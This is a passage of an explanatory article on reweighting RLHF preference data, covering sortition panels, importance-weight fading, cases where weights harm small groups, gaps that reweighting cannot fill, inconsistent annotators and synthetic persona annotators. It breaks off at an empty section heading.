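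The F1 score hardly moved. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of flagged tweets that deserved a flag with the share of tweets deserving a flag that got one. It depends only on the model's yes-or-no answers, and few of these change when the probabilities shift by a few points.

The calibration measure can also hide errors, because a prediction that is too high for one tweet can cancel one that is too low for another. Eckman and colleagues first published it under the name and formula of a stricter measure, which takes the error on each tweet before averaging, and corrected the paper after a reader, Narjes Tahaei, spotted the mistake. On the stricter measure, the results followed the pattern of the F1 scores. PAIR therefore recovered the overall rate of offensiveness but did not clearly improve the predictions for individual tweets. This limits how far the result applies to preference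 data, since a reward model with the right average is of little use if it scores individual replies wrongly.

PAIR did not clearly improve results for hate speech. Only about 17% of the labels were positive, and the model trained on copied labels performed much like those trained on unbalanced ones. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and to the simulation's design, because type A's probability of seeing hate speech can't fall below zero and was already close to zero for many tweets. On ambiguous tweets, which 40% to 60% of people had marked, they saw signs of improvement for hate speech too.

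The simulation is also built to meet both of the survey statisticians' conditions. Every tweet has labels from both types of annotator, and annotators of the same type have the same probability of objecting to a given tweet, so there is no selection within groups. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that group membership alone drives the differences between their annotators. The experiment shows that copying can carry a correct survey correction through to a trained classifier, but not how often real annotator pools meet the conditions.

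### Sortition: a citizens' assembly of annotators

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested reweighting on real preference data. They chose annotators from PRISM by sortition, which means selecting people by lot, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies.

The panel had quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, based on the US adult population. Each group's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the population, so a group that makes up 20% of adults would get between 18% and 22% of the seats. As with raking, the quotas applied to one attribute at a time. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

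Many different panels of 145 would qualify. An algorithm called LEXIMIN assigns each panel a probability so that the smallest chance any annotator has of being selected is as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. When a panel is drawn using these probabilities, annotator $i$ has a probability $\pi_i$ of being on it.

Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel $S$ and trained only on its members' comparisons:

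$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i, \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j\,:\,r_j = i} \ell_j$$

Here $k$ is the panel size, $\ell_j$ is the DPO loss on comparison $j$, $r_j$ is the annotator who made it, and $N_i$ is the number of comparisons annotator $i$ made. Dividing by $N_i$ gives everyone on the panel equal weight, however many comparisons they made.

For the Soft Panel, they kept all 1,394 annotators and weighted each by the chance of selection:

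$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i\, L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

These weights are closely related to post-stratification weights. Suppose a panel of 100 drawn from the A/B pool has 50 people from each group. Each of the 800 people in A then has a 6.25% chance of selection, and each of the 200 in B has a 25% chance. The ratio is one to four, the same as that of the post-stratification weights, 0.625 and 2.5.

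Sana and colleagues compared the two schemes with ordinary DPO on all the PRISM comparisons ("Full") and on only those from PRISM's census-matched American sample ("US-Rep"). The main experiment used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open eight-billion-parameter model, which has not been trained as a chat assistant.

They scored the models against a 75-clause "constitution" that about 1,000 American adults had drawn up in an earlier project by proposing rules and voting on them online. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause, then ranked the answers of the four trained models and the untrained one five times for each question. The reliability of the results therefore depends on GPT-5.2's judgement.

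| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Average passes through the data | Average number of rivals beaten (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the Soft Panel beat Full 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The Hard Panel beat Full 61.8% of the time (60.2% to 63.4%) and beat US-Rep 57.6% of the time (56.1% to 59.2%). The ranking was the same for smaller models with one and three billion parameters.

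The abstract from February 2026 credits these gains to enforcing representativeness when collecting preferences "rather than post-hoc correction". This description is odd because both panels reuse data that Kirk and colleagues had already collected. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), now titled *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and tests of other panel sizes and weighting functions. It makes a more cautious claim, calling the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still gives the best result on PRISM, but the Soft Panel is more competitive when selecting a panel means discarding much higher-quality data.

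### Why did the Hard Panel win?

Representativeness alone can't explain the Hard Panel's lead, because the two schemes have the same target. The lottery gives annotator $i$ a seat with probability $\pi_i$, so the expected Hard Panel loss across draws is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$. Since the probabilities add up to $k$, the number of seats, this is exactly the Soft Panel loss, as Sana and colleagues prove. If matching the US population were what mattered, the Soft Panel should do at least as well as a typical Hard Panel, and perhaps better, since it learns from ten times as many comparisons. Instead, the Hard Panel's lead over the Soft Panel is about six times the Soft Panel's lead over Full.

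Sana and colleagues suggest that the Hard Panel beat US-Rep because LEXIMIN protects people in scarce groups and treats demographically identical people alike. The Soft Panel gets its weights from the same lottery and shares both properties, yet it ranked below US-Rep.

Repetition is a more likely explanation for at least part of the gap. Every model trained for 3,538 steps, which is two passes through the full dataset. The Hard Panel's dataset is a tenth of the size, so its model trained on each comparison about 20 times. The ranking of the trained models in the table also matches how many times each went through its data, with the Soft Panel and Full tied. A base model has a lot to learn about answering questions, and training on a small set of examples many times may teach it more about how to do so, regardless of who supplied them.

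Sana and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They measured how much training had changed each model's parameters and found larger changes for the Hard Panel and US-Rep. They retrained those two with fewer steps (2,200 and 2,100) so that the changes matched those of the other models. The ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank only modestly. For example, the Hard Panel's lead over US-Rep fell from 0.34 to 0.32 rivals beaten.

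That is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the Hard Panel model had just changed more. The repetition remains, though, because 2,200 steps is still more than 12 passes through the panel's data. The check also suggests how small the Soft Panel's advantage is, since its lead over Full fell from 0.076 to 0.066 when only the other models in the comparison had changed.

The result may also be partly due to luck. Sana and colleagues drew a single panel and calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the judge's rankings, so the intervals don't account for the possibility that another 145 people would have produced a worse model. That is a real risk, given how much PRISM's rankings varied between random groups of 100 people.

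Most of the panel's members also lived outside the United States, although quotas made the panel resemble American adults in traits such as age and religion. Only 56 of the 145 members belonged to PRISM's US study group, and 27 were in Britain. If living in the United States made annotators better guides to an American constitution, US-Rep should have had the advantage, but it did worse than the Hard Panel.

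The comparison between the Soft Panel and Full is the real test of reweighting, but it appears to have its own confound. Sana and colleagues describe dividing by $N_i$ only for the two panels. They list Full as "unweighted" and describe it as DPO on all pairs, so prolific annotators apparently counted for more in Full but not in the Soft Panel. The 52.0% win rate would then reflect both the demographic weights and the correction for how many pairs each person contributed. US-Rep seems to have lacked this correction too, which could account for some of the Hard Panel's lead over it.

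Sana and colleagues may have held the Soft Panel back by dividing the weighted loss in each training step by the total weight of the comparisons in that batch. In a batch of one, the weight would cancel out. In batches of two from the A/B pool, group B would get about 30% of the influence instead of the intended 50%. The reported step counts imply batches of about 32, where B would get more than 48%, so the shortfall is probably small unless the software normalised smaller pieces of each batch separately.

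Training two more models would resolve much of this uncertainty. One would be trained on 145 annotators drawn at random without quotas, for the same number of steps, and ideally repeated on several such draws. The other would be trained on all annotators, counting each one equally but using no demographic weights. Until someone trains these models, the best estimate is that demographic reweighting on PRISM gained two percentage points or less over chance.

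### Why weights can wear off

Weights matter when a model is too small to fit every annotator's comparisons, because they influence which ones it gets wrong. A network large enough to fit every comparison in its training data makes no errors there for the weights to influence.

When a comparison has only one annotator, all of its weight is on the same side, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The best-fitting margin is therefore infinite whether the annotator's weight is 0.6 or 2.5. In PAIR's experiment, by contrast, A and B annotators disagreed about the same tweets. A model cannot match both groups' labels, so the weights determine where its best-fitting prediction falls between them.

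A little algebra shows how the effect fades. Once the margin $m$ is large, the loss on a comparison is close to $e^{-m}$. Giving it a weight of $w$ makes this

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

which is the loss of an unweighted comparison whose margin is smaller by $\ln w$. A weight of four is therefore worth a fixed head start of about 1.4. That is a lot when margins are around one and very little when they have grown to 20.

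Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this fading in practice. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs early in training, but this effect had largely disappeared after many passes through the training data. Networks trained with different weights then agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks trained with the same weights but different random starting settings (78%).

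L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect because it stops margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton found relying on L2 regularisation unsatisfactory because a developer would have to tune an unrelated setting to get the intended weighting. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a formal theory of why the weights' effect fades.

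Removing examples did change what Byrd and Lipton's networks predicted, and weights failed to undo the change. This may be relevant to the panels, because the Hard Panel removes annotators while the Soft Panel weights them. But fading is unlikely to be the main reason for the Soft Panel's small gain, because its model trained for only two passes. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, compared with the usual three or four passes of training. The Soft Panel model, with eight billion parameters, may fit its data faster than BERT did. Fading is a more serious concern for anyone who weights a small dataset and trains on it for many passes.

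Later theory suggests that DPO could have the same problem. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that DPO becomes a form of logistic regression if the model's response to small parameter changes is roughly linear. Under standard assumptions, its updates then converge to the direction that maximizes the smallest margin. The same result led Byrd and Lipton to suspect that weights would stop mattering, because this direction depends on which comparisons are in the data and not on their weights. Real training stops long before this limit, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that weights can still help match the training data to the target population in a finite number of steps.

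*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiments with group weights in DPO. The experiments simulated two groups with 300 comparisons in total and tested three methods: plain DPO, DPO with each group weighted by the inverse of its size, and an adaptive method that keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. Inverse-size weighting helped when the groups differed only in size. It had no effect when the groups were equally large but had different preferences, because the weights were equal. When the groups differed in both size and preferences, it did much worse than the adaptive method.

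Ramesh and colleagues then tried adaptive weights on a real language model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved results for the two groups that started out worst by giving them more weight. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five. A group can be hard for a model to learn even when it has plenty of data, and weights based on population shares would not correct for this. Adaptive weights are meant to protect whichever group is worst served, even if that gives a small group far more influence than its share of the population.

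For the real data, Ramesh and colleagues replaced DPO with a variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO), because DPO tends to push the probability of the preferred reply towards one. IPO gives every margin a finite target and penalises the squared distance from it. This stops margins from growing without limit, but the weights can still lose their effect, because a model large enough to match every target exactly has zero loss under any weights.

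Other work suggests that plain DPO does leave disparities that weights might correct. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on PRISM tended to have smaller margins for education groups with few comparisons, and found the same pattern on a second dataset, Community Alignment. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), training on conflicting preferences steadily raised the margins for majority preferences, while those for minority preferences stayed negative and got worse, so more of the same training would not have helped the minority. Neither result shows that weighting by population share would have helped.

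### When reweighting moves errors onto a small group

Reweighting can also harm a group it is supposed to help. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) studied a popular scheme from algorithmic fairness research. The scheme weights each combination of group and outcome so that the outcome is equally common in every group after weighting.

They simulated 3,000 datasets in which a classifier had to predict a fairly rare event, such as an illness. In the most troubling case, the minority was 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the event, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed, which would look like progress on a fairness report, but about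 three quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the pattern held for all six types of classifier they tried.

The harm comes from the weights. The event's rate is 10.7% in the simulated population overall and 13.5% in the minority, so each minority case gets a weight of 10.7 / 13.5, or about 0.79. This corrects for the minority's higher rate as if it were a bias. The majority's rate is close to the overall rate, so its weights stay near 1.

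In preference data, weights of this kind would reduce the influence of the choices that distinguish a small group. If older annotators preferred formal replies more often than everyone else, each of their votes for a formal reply would count for less. Post-stratification, PAIR and the Soft Panel avoid this because their weights depend on who the annotator is, not on which reply they chose. But they still shift influence from some annotators to others, and a developer who checks only overall accuracy could miss the effect on either group.

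## What can reweighting not recover?

Reweighting changes how much each existing judgement counts. It cannot supply judgements that nobody made or correct misleading ones. Some of these problems require asking different people and others require asking different questions, so it matters which kind a dataset has.

### Groups with no annotators

PRISM's participants lived in only one African country and two South American ones, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* To represent Nigeria by reweighting, a developer would have to assume that Nigerians want what PRISM's South Africans want, and could not test that assumption with PRISM's data.

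Gaps within a country are easier to miss. Suppose a population has equal numbers of men with degrees, men without, women with degrees and women without. A pool of 50 men with degrees and 50 women without them matches that population on sex and on education. Raking would leave every weight at one, and Kish's formula would give an effective sample size of 100, the highest possible. Yet the pool includes no men without degrees and no women with them, who together make up half the population. A regression model can't fill the gap either, because it can't separate the effects of sex and education when every man in the pool has a degree and no woman does.

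Real annotator pools have gaps like this. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) lists all but the rarest combinations of demographic attributes among people who labelled Spanish and English texts. The group that labelled Spanish texts included 34 Latina women aged 23 to 45 from the Americas with bachelor's degrees, while the English group included none. Nine Black women from Africa in the same age range and with the same education labelled English texts, but none labelled Spanish texts.

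The direct remedy is to recruit the missing people. Where that is impractical, a survey done for another purpose may already have recorded their values. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started with the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed nationally representative samples face to face, reaching 156,658 people in 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education, and kept the questions about what people ought to do, such as how to balance family and leisure. Language models then turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted those answers and one that didn't, producing about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs.

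Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to tune a separate Llama model for each of five countries. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas that score a respondent on nine cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy, and compared the results with each country's scores from an older survey of managers. Tuning cut the average distance between a model's scores and its country's scores by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). In a separate comparison for India, training on data from invented personas cut the distance by 7.0%, while the same amount of PLURAL data cut it by 18.1%, so the real survey answers seem to matter.

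When Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators which reply was more typical of their country's values, people from India and Japan chose the tuned model's reply over the original model's about 70% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which was not significantly better than chance. The test did not measure which reply evaluators preferred. It could not be run in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there, the same shortage that makes such data necessary. The tuned models also resembled one another far more than the countries did, keeping only about 18% of the variation between countries.

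A survey of values is an imperfect substitute for preference data. Someone who tells an interviewer that religion matters a lot to them may still dislike an assistant that brings it up. When PRISM asked participants how an AI should behave, 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale. PLURAL can provide evidence about the beliefs of a group missing from the preference data, but it relies on a language model to infer what those beliefs imply for a reply.

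### Annotators who are unlike the rest of their group

A group with plenty of annotators can still be misrepresented. In the A/B example, each group makes up half of the population, but 800 of the 1,000 annotators come from A. As before, 70% of A and 40% of B prefer reply 1, so the true population figure is 55%. Now suppose B's 200 annotators are not typical of B, and 55% of them prefer reply 1.

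The raw estimate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 55% = 67%. Post-stratification gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 55% = 62.5%. The error falls from 12 points to 7.5, so more than 60% of it remains.

| Source of error | Raw estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Too few annotators from B | 9 points | 0 |
| B's annotators differ from the rest of B | 3 points | 7.5 points |
| Total | 12 points | 7.5 points |

Weighting removes the first error completely but multiplies the second by 2.5, the weight it gives to B.

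Nothing in the dataset would reveal the second error, just as correcting the education mix in the Household Pulse survey did not reveal that its vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high. Preference data may have the same problem. A 70-year-old who signs up to a crowdwork platform and spends an hour chatting with language models is probably more comfortable with technology than most 70-year-olds, and may want different things from an assistant.

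Larger and better-designed datasets have the same problem. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) present the Community Alignment dataset, which includes subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in five countries. They deliberately avoid calling these subsets representative, and reserve the word for a separate survey that also matched education and region. But that survey recruited through YouGov, and matching on more attributes does not make people who join a polling company's panel typical of those who don't.

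It would help to ask a random sample of group B to judge some of the same pairs as the existing annotators, and to keep trying to reach people who don't respond at first. The sample need not be large to expose a serious problem. In the example, comparing 100 randomly chosen members of B with the 200 annotators would show a statistically significant difference about seven times in ten. Correcting the estimate precisely would take more people, and a developer would have to repeat the check for different kinds of prompt.

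### Differences that demographics do not capture

Demographic weights can only correct differences between demographic groups. In the A/B pool, weighting moves the estimate by 0.3 times the gap between the two groups' annotators. The estimate moves nine points when the gap is 30 points and less than one point when the gap is three, but the loss of precision is the same in both cases. If the pool is skewed on something else, such as religious feeling or enthusiasm for chatbots, weights based on age and sex correct that skew only to the extent that the trait correlates with age and sex.

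It therefore matters how closely preferences follow demographics, and the evidence is mixed. To calibrate a reward model to each person, Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted an offset and a slope for each of 1,394 PRISM participants. The offset captures how high a participant tends to rate, and the slope captures how much their rating rises with the reward model's score. Of six attributes (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency), only gender had an effect that survived correction for multiple testing, and only on the offset, where it accounted for 1.8% of the variation (eta squared = 0.018).

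This finding concerns how people use the slider, not which reply they prefer. Someone who rates two replies 60 and 40 has a different offset from someone who rates them 90 and 70, but both prefer the first. Raj proves that shifting a person's scores, or stretching them by a positive factor, never changes which reply they rate highest. Two groups could therefore use the slider in the same way and prefer opposite replies. The slope is slightly more informative, since people who disagree with the reward model should have flatter slopes. But using only a narrow part of the slider should also flatten the slope.

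*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether demographics help predict annotators' judgements. The study combined five datasets, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. It trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rating, using the same kind of output layer as a reward model. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

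When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same annotators, demographics improved its predictions, but ID numbers improved them much more. Demographics made almost no difference for new annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the improvement for familiar annotators to those with a unique combination of attributes, which the model had been using to identify individuals. Demographics did not consistently improve predictions for annotators with common combinations.

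These results count against predicting an individual's judgement from a demographic profile. They count less against reweighting, which needs only the group averages to differ. Suppose 60% of A and 52% of B prefer reply 1. The best guess for any individual in either group is reply 1, so knowing the group doesn't improve a model's guesses. Weighting the A/B pool would still move the estimate by 2.4 points. The datasets also covered only American annotators and contained ratings of single texts, not choices between replies. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge an earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse.

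Studies that compare groups directly do find differences, though many are small:

- In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), people compared replies from different models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The figure was 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Ranks can exaggerate disagreement, because models with similar scores swap places easily.
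- *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined labels for social media posts about a US election. The strongest link was between an annotator's political ideology and whether they marked a post as speculation. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.27.
- Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for warmth or friendliness, and people with a graduate degree were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. These regressions were exploratory, so some of the links may be chance.
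- *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* fine-tuned models on feedback from different groups. Models tuned on women's feedback produced slightly less toxic text than those tuned on men's, and models tuned on liberals' feedback scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives'. Both differences were statistically significant.

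Demographic weighting should therefore correct some of the bias, but probably not much on most prompts. Weighting by age and politics looks more useful than weighting by ethnicity for general chat, though the opposite may well be true for a prompt about racism.

To go further, a dataset would need to record traits more closely related to the judgement, such as religiosity or attitudes to free speech. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexism labels in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. Collecting many judgements from each person also helps model that person, but does not show how many others in the population are like them.

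### Replies that nobody was offered

Even a perfect sample of annotators can only choose between the replies on the screen. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers two secular replies, every annotator has to pick one of them, and their choices contain no information about how many would have preferred a religious reply.

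To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and prepared three contrasting replies to each. In most sets, the replies differed along one of two dimensions that researchers use to compare values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Each participant saw 20 prompts and, for each one, chose among the three replies and a standard one from Llama.

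People in every country differed widely on both dimensions. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 leading language models and used GPT-4o to place the replies on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores were secular and focused on self-expression. Only 41% of participants' scores were at least as secular and as focused on self-expression as the lowest model scores, so the other 59% fell outside the models' range.

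Drawing several replies from the same model did little to widen the range of values expressed. A set of four replies included at least one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not reliably help, because different wording can express the same values.

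The remedy is to make the replies differ on purpose, which Zhang and colleagues call negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a reply expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

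They then tested what a model could learn from each kind of set. GPT-4o picked whichever reply to PRISM's prompts better matched a chosen value, such as traditional values, and they trained Llama models on those choices. GPT-4o then judged whether the tuned or untuned models' replies expressed the value better. The tuned models won only about half the time when trained on PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models, but about 70% to 90% of the time when trained on contrasting replies from a single model.

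This experiment is a severe test of reweighting because GPT-4o acted as an annotator pool in which everybody held the same values, the most extreme weighting a developer could apply. Even then, the models learned almost nothing about those values from ordinary replies. Giving religious annotators ten times the weight would not help if they had never seen a religious reply. The experiment doesn't show what people prefer, since GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results.

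Community Alignment applies the remedy with human annotators. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% are in languages other than English. Annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap also makes weights more useful, because researchers can use them to decide how a model should balance people who disagree about the same replies.

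Zhang and colleagues measured variety on two dimensions of values, so the sets of contrasting replies may still lack variety in other respects, such as tone or willingness to discuss a risky subject. The model must also write each view convincingly, or annotators may reject a traditional reply because it is a caricature.

People can't express some of their preferences by choosing between replies. Among PRISM's written answers, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found many preferences that depended on context, such as wanting an AI never to sound human unless asked to. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant citing reliable sources, others following expert consensus, and others stating unpopular views. A single choice cannot distinguish between these meanings, but written explanations can, and annotators supplied them for 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons.

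### Answers that change when the question is repeated

Reweighting also assumes that each judgement records a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They searched PRISM for pairs of near-identical prompts and replies rated by the same person. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the figure was 36%, though the prompts in those pairs were less alike.

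In 44 of PRISM's inconsistent pairs, the prompt, reply and model were identical. One person rated the same friendly response to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people with no real opinion. Most of the rest involved replies that a person could reasonably see in two ways. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

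Some of this inconsistency may be harmless. PRISM's participants rated several replies side by side, so the same greeting could deserve a high score next to a poor reply and a low score next to a better one, even if the participant's preferences stayed the same. The PluriHarms results are harder to explain this way. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

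Random answers pull every group's result towards 50% and make the groups look more alike. If a fifth of the answers in the original A/B example were coin flips, the share preferring reply 1 would appear as 66% in A instead of 70%, and 42% in B instead of 40%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 24. Unstable answers may therefore be one reason demographics seem to explain so little.

In PluriHarms, however, the inconsistency was not purely random. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that amount, although the abstract presents the full 13 points as the effect of removing people. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

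The reversed verdicts show that the result depends on whose answers count, but they don't show that the remaining annotators were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because the scale stops there, so filtering for consistency may partly select the strictest raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Weighting annotators by demographics can't correct for their inconsistency, because their demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of it. Nor would weighting remove an error that all groups share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' choices in the same direction. This is still only a hypothesis, though the paper includes a plan for testing it.

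Developers could detect much of the instability by asking some questions twice, with different wording and the replies in a different order. They could also let people say that they have no preference. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, participants aged 18 to 34 chose a tie 9.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for those aged 55 and over. But repetition won't reveal every problem. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" will consistently answer a question the developer didn't intend, and discovering this may take an interview.

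## How do synthetic persona annotators work, and do they match real people?

Synthetic persona annotators are an attempt to supply the judgement of people who never took part, which neither weights nor repeated questions can do. A developer describes a missing person, such as a retired nurse in Ohio, gives a language model the description and two replies, and records the model's choice as if it were the nurse's.

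### Silicon sampling

The method comes from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced "silicon sampling", in which a language model answers questions in the role of each person in a real survey. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters. From each respondent's answers, they wrote a short first-person backstory that included race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and interest in politics. Each backstory ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and they recorded how likely GPT-3 was to complete it with each candidate's name.

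Internet users are not typical of voters, and GPT-3 learned from text taken from the internet. Silicon sampling therefore takes the mix of people from a representative survey. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, the estimate is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P_{\text{model}}(V \mid B)\; P_{\text{survey}}(B)$$

This is post-stratification, except that a language model supplies each group's answer instead of members of the group. It works only if the model gets $P(V \mid B)$ right, as Argyle and colleagues point out.

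GPT-3's predicted vote shares were fairly close to the respondents'. It predicted a Republican share of the two-party vote of 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the respondents, and 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7%. For the 2020 election, which was held after GPT-3's training text ended, it predicted 47.2%, compared with 41.2%. The predicted vote matched the respondent's own vote 85% to 89% of the time.

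Much of that accuracy probably came from the party and ideology stated in each backstory. Predictions were right 97% of the time for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% of the time for independents, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Argyle and colleagues suggested using silicon samples to try out questions and hypotheses before paying for a human study, and did not claim to simulate individuals. Choices between chatbot replies are harder to predict from a profile than votes are.

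### A population of invented people

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, applied the idea to preference data. They wanted a test bed for methods that adapt a model to different users, and built it in five steps:

1. They drew attributes such as age, race, occupation and income from the US Census Bureau's records of individual (anonymous) people. GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, screened the profiles, and they discarded about 8.5% as inconsistent.
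2. They added invented traits. Personality scores came from published frequencies, core values and quirks came from a list they had compiled, and GPT-4 filled in open-ended details such as lifestyle. One of the 1,586 finished personas is a retired manager of 73, born in the Philippines, who gardens and gestures as she speaks. Another is a girl of 10 who hums while concentrating.
3. They took 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 had classed as likely to divide opinion, and assigned 200 at random to each persona.
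4. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing the persona, then criticised its answer from the persona's point of view and rewrote it.
5. They recorded the rewrite as the preferred reply and the original as the rejected one, which gave 1,586 × 200 = 317,200 pairs.

Castricato and colleagues assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewrite, so no human or synthetic annotator chose between the two replies in the last step. They tested this assumption by asking GPT-4 to judge as the persona, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had also written both replies, so the test shows only that it portrayed the persona similarly when judging and when rewriting.

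The rewrite instructions added a preference for short replies. They told GPT-4 that the persona "prefers short answers" and would hate a long one, and that the new reply had to be shorter than the old. The same wording was used for the gardener and the ten-year-old. A model trained on these pairs could therefore lower its loss by writing shorter replies, without learning what each persona prefers.

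In one check, Castricato and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with those of people imitating the same personas. They recruited 80 participants through Prolific, assigned four to each of 20 personas, and asked which replies that persona would prefer. They took the majority answer of three of the four as the human answer. GPT-4's agreement with these human answers mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

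This is good evidence that GPT-4 reads a character description much as people do, but it is little evidence about the preferences of the people described. The instructions told participants to ignore their own preferences, so a young man imitating a 73-year-old woman could agree with GPT-4 because both relied on the same stereotype. Castricato and colleagues never asked members of the portrayed groups which reply they themselves preferred. They acknowledge that the feedback may not match real preferences and that role-playing may be worse for under-represented groups.

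### Filling in missing answers

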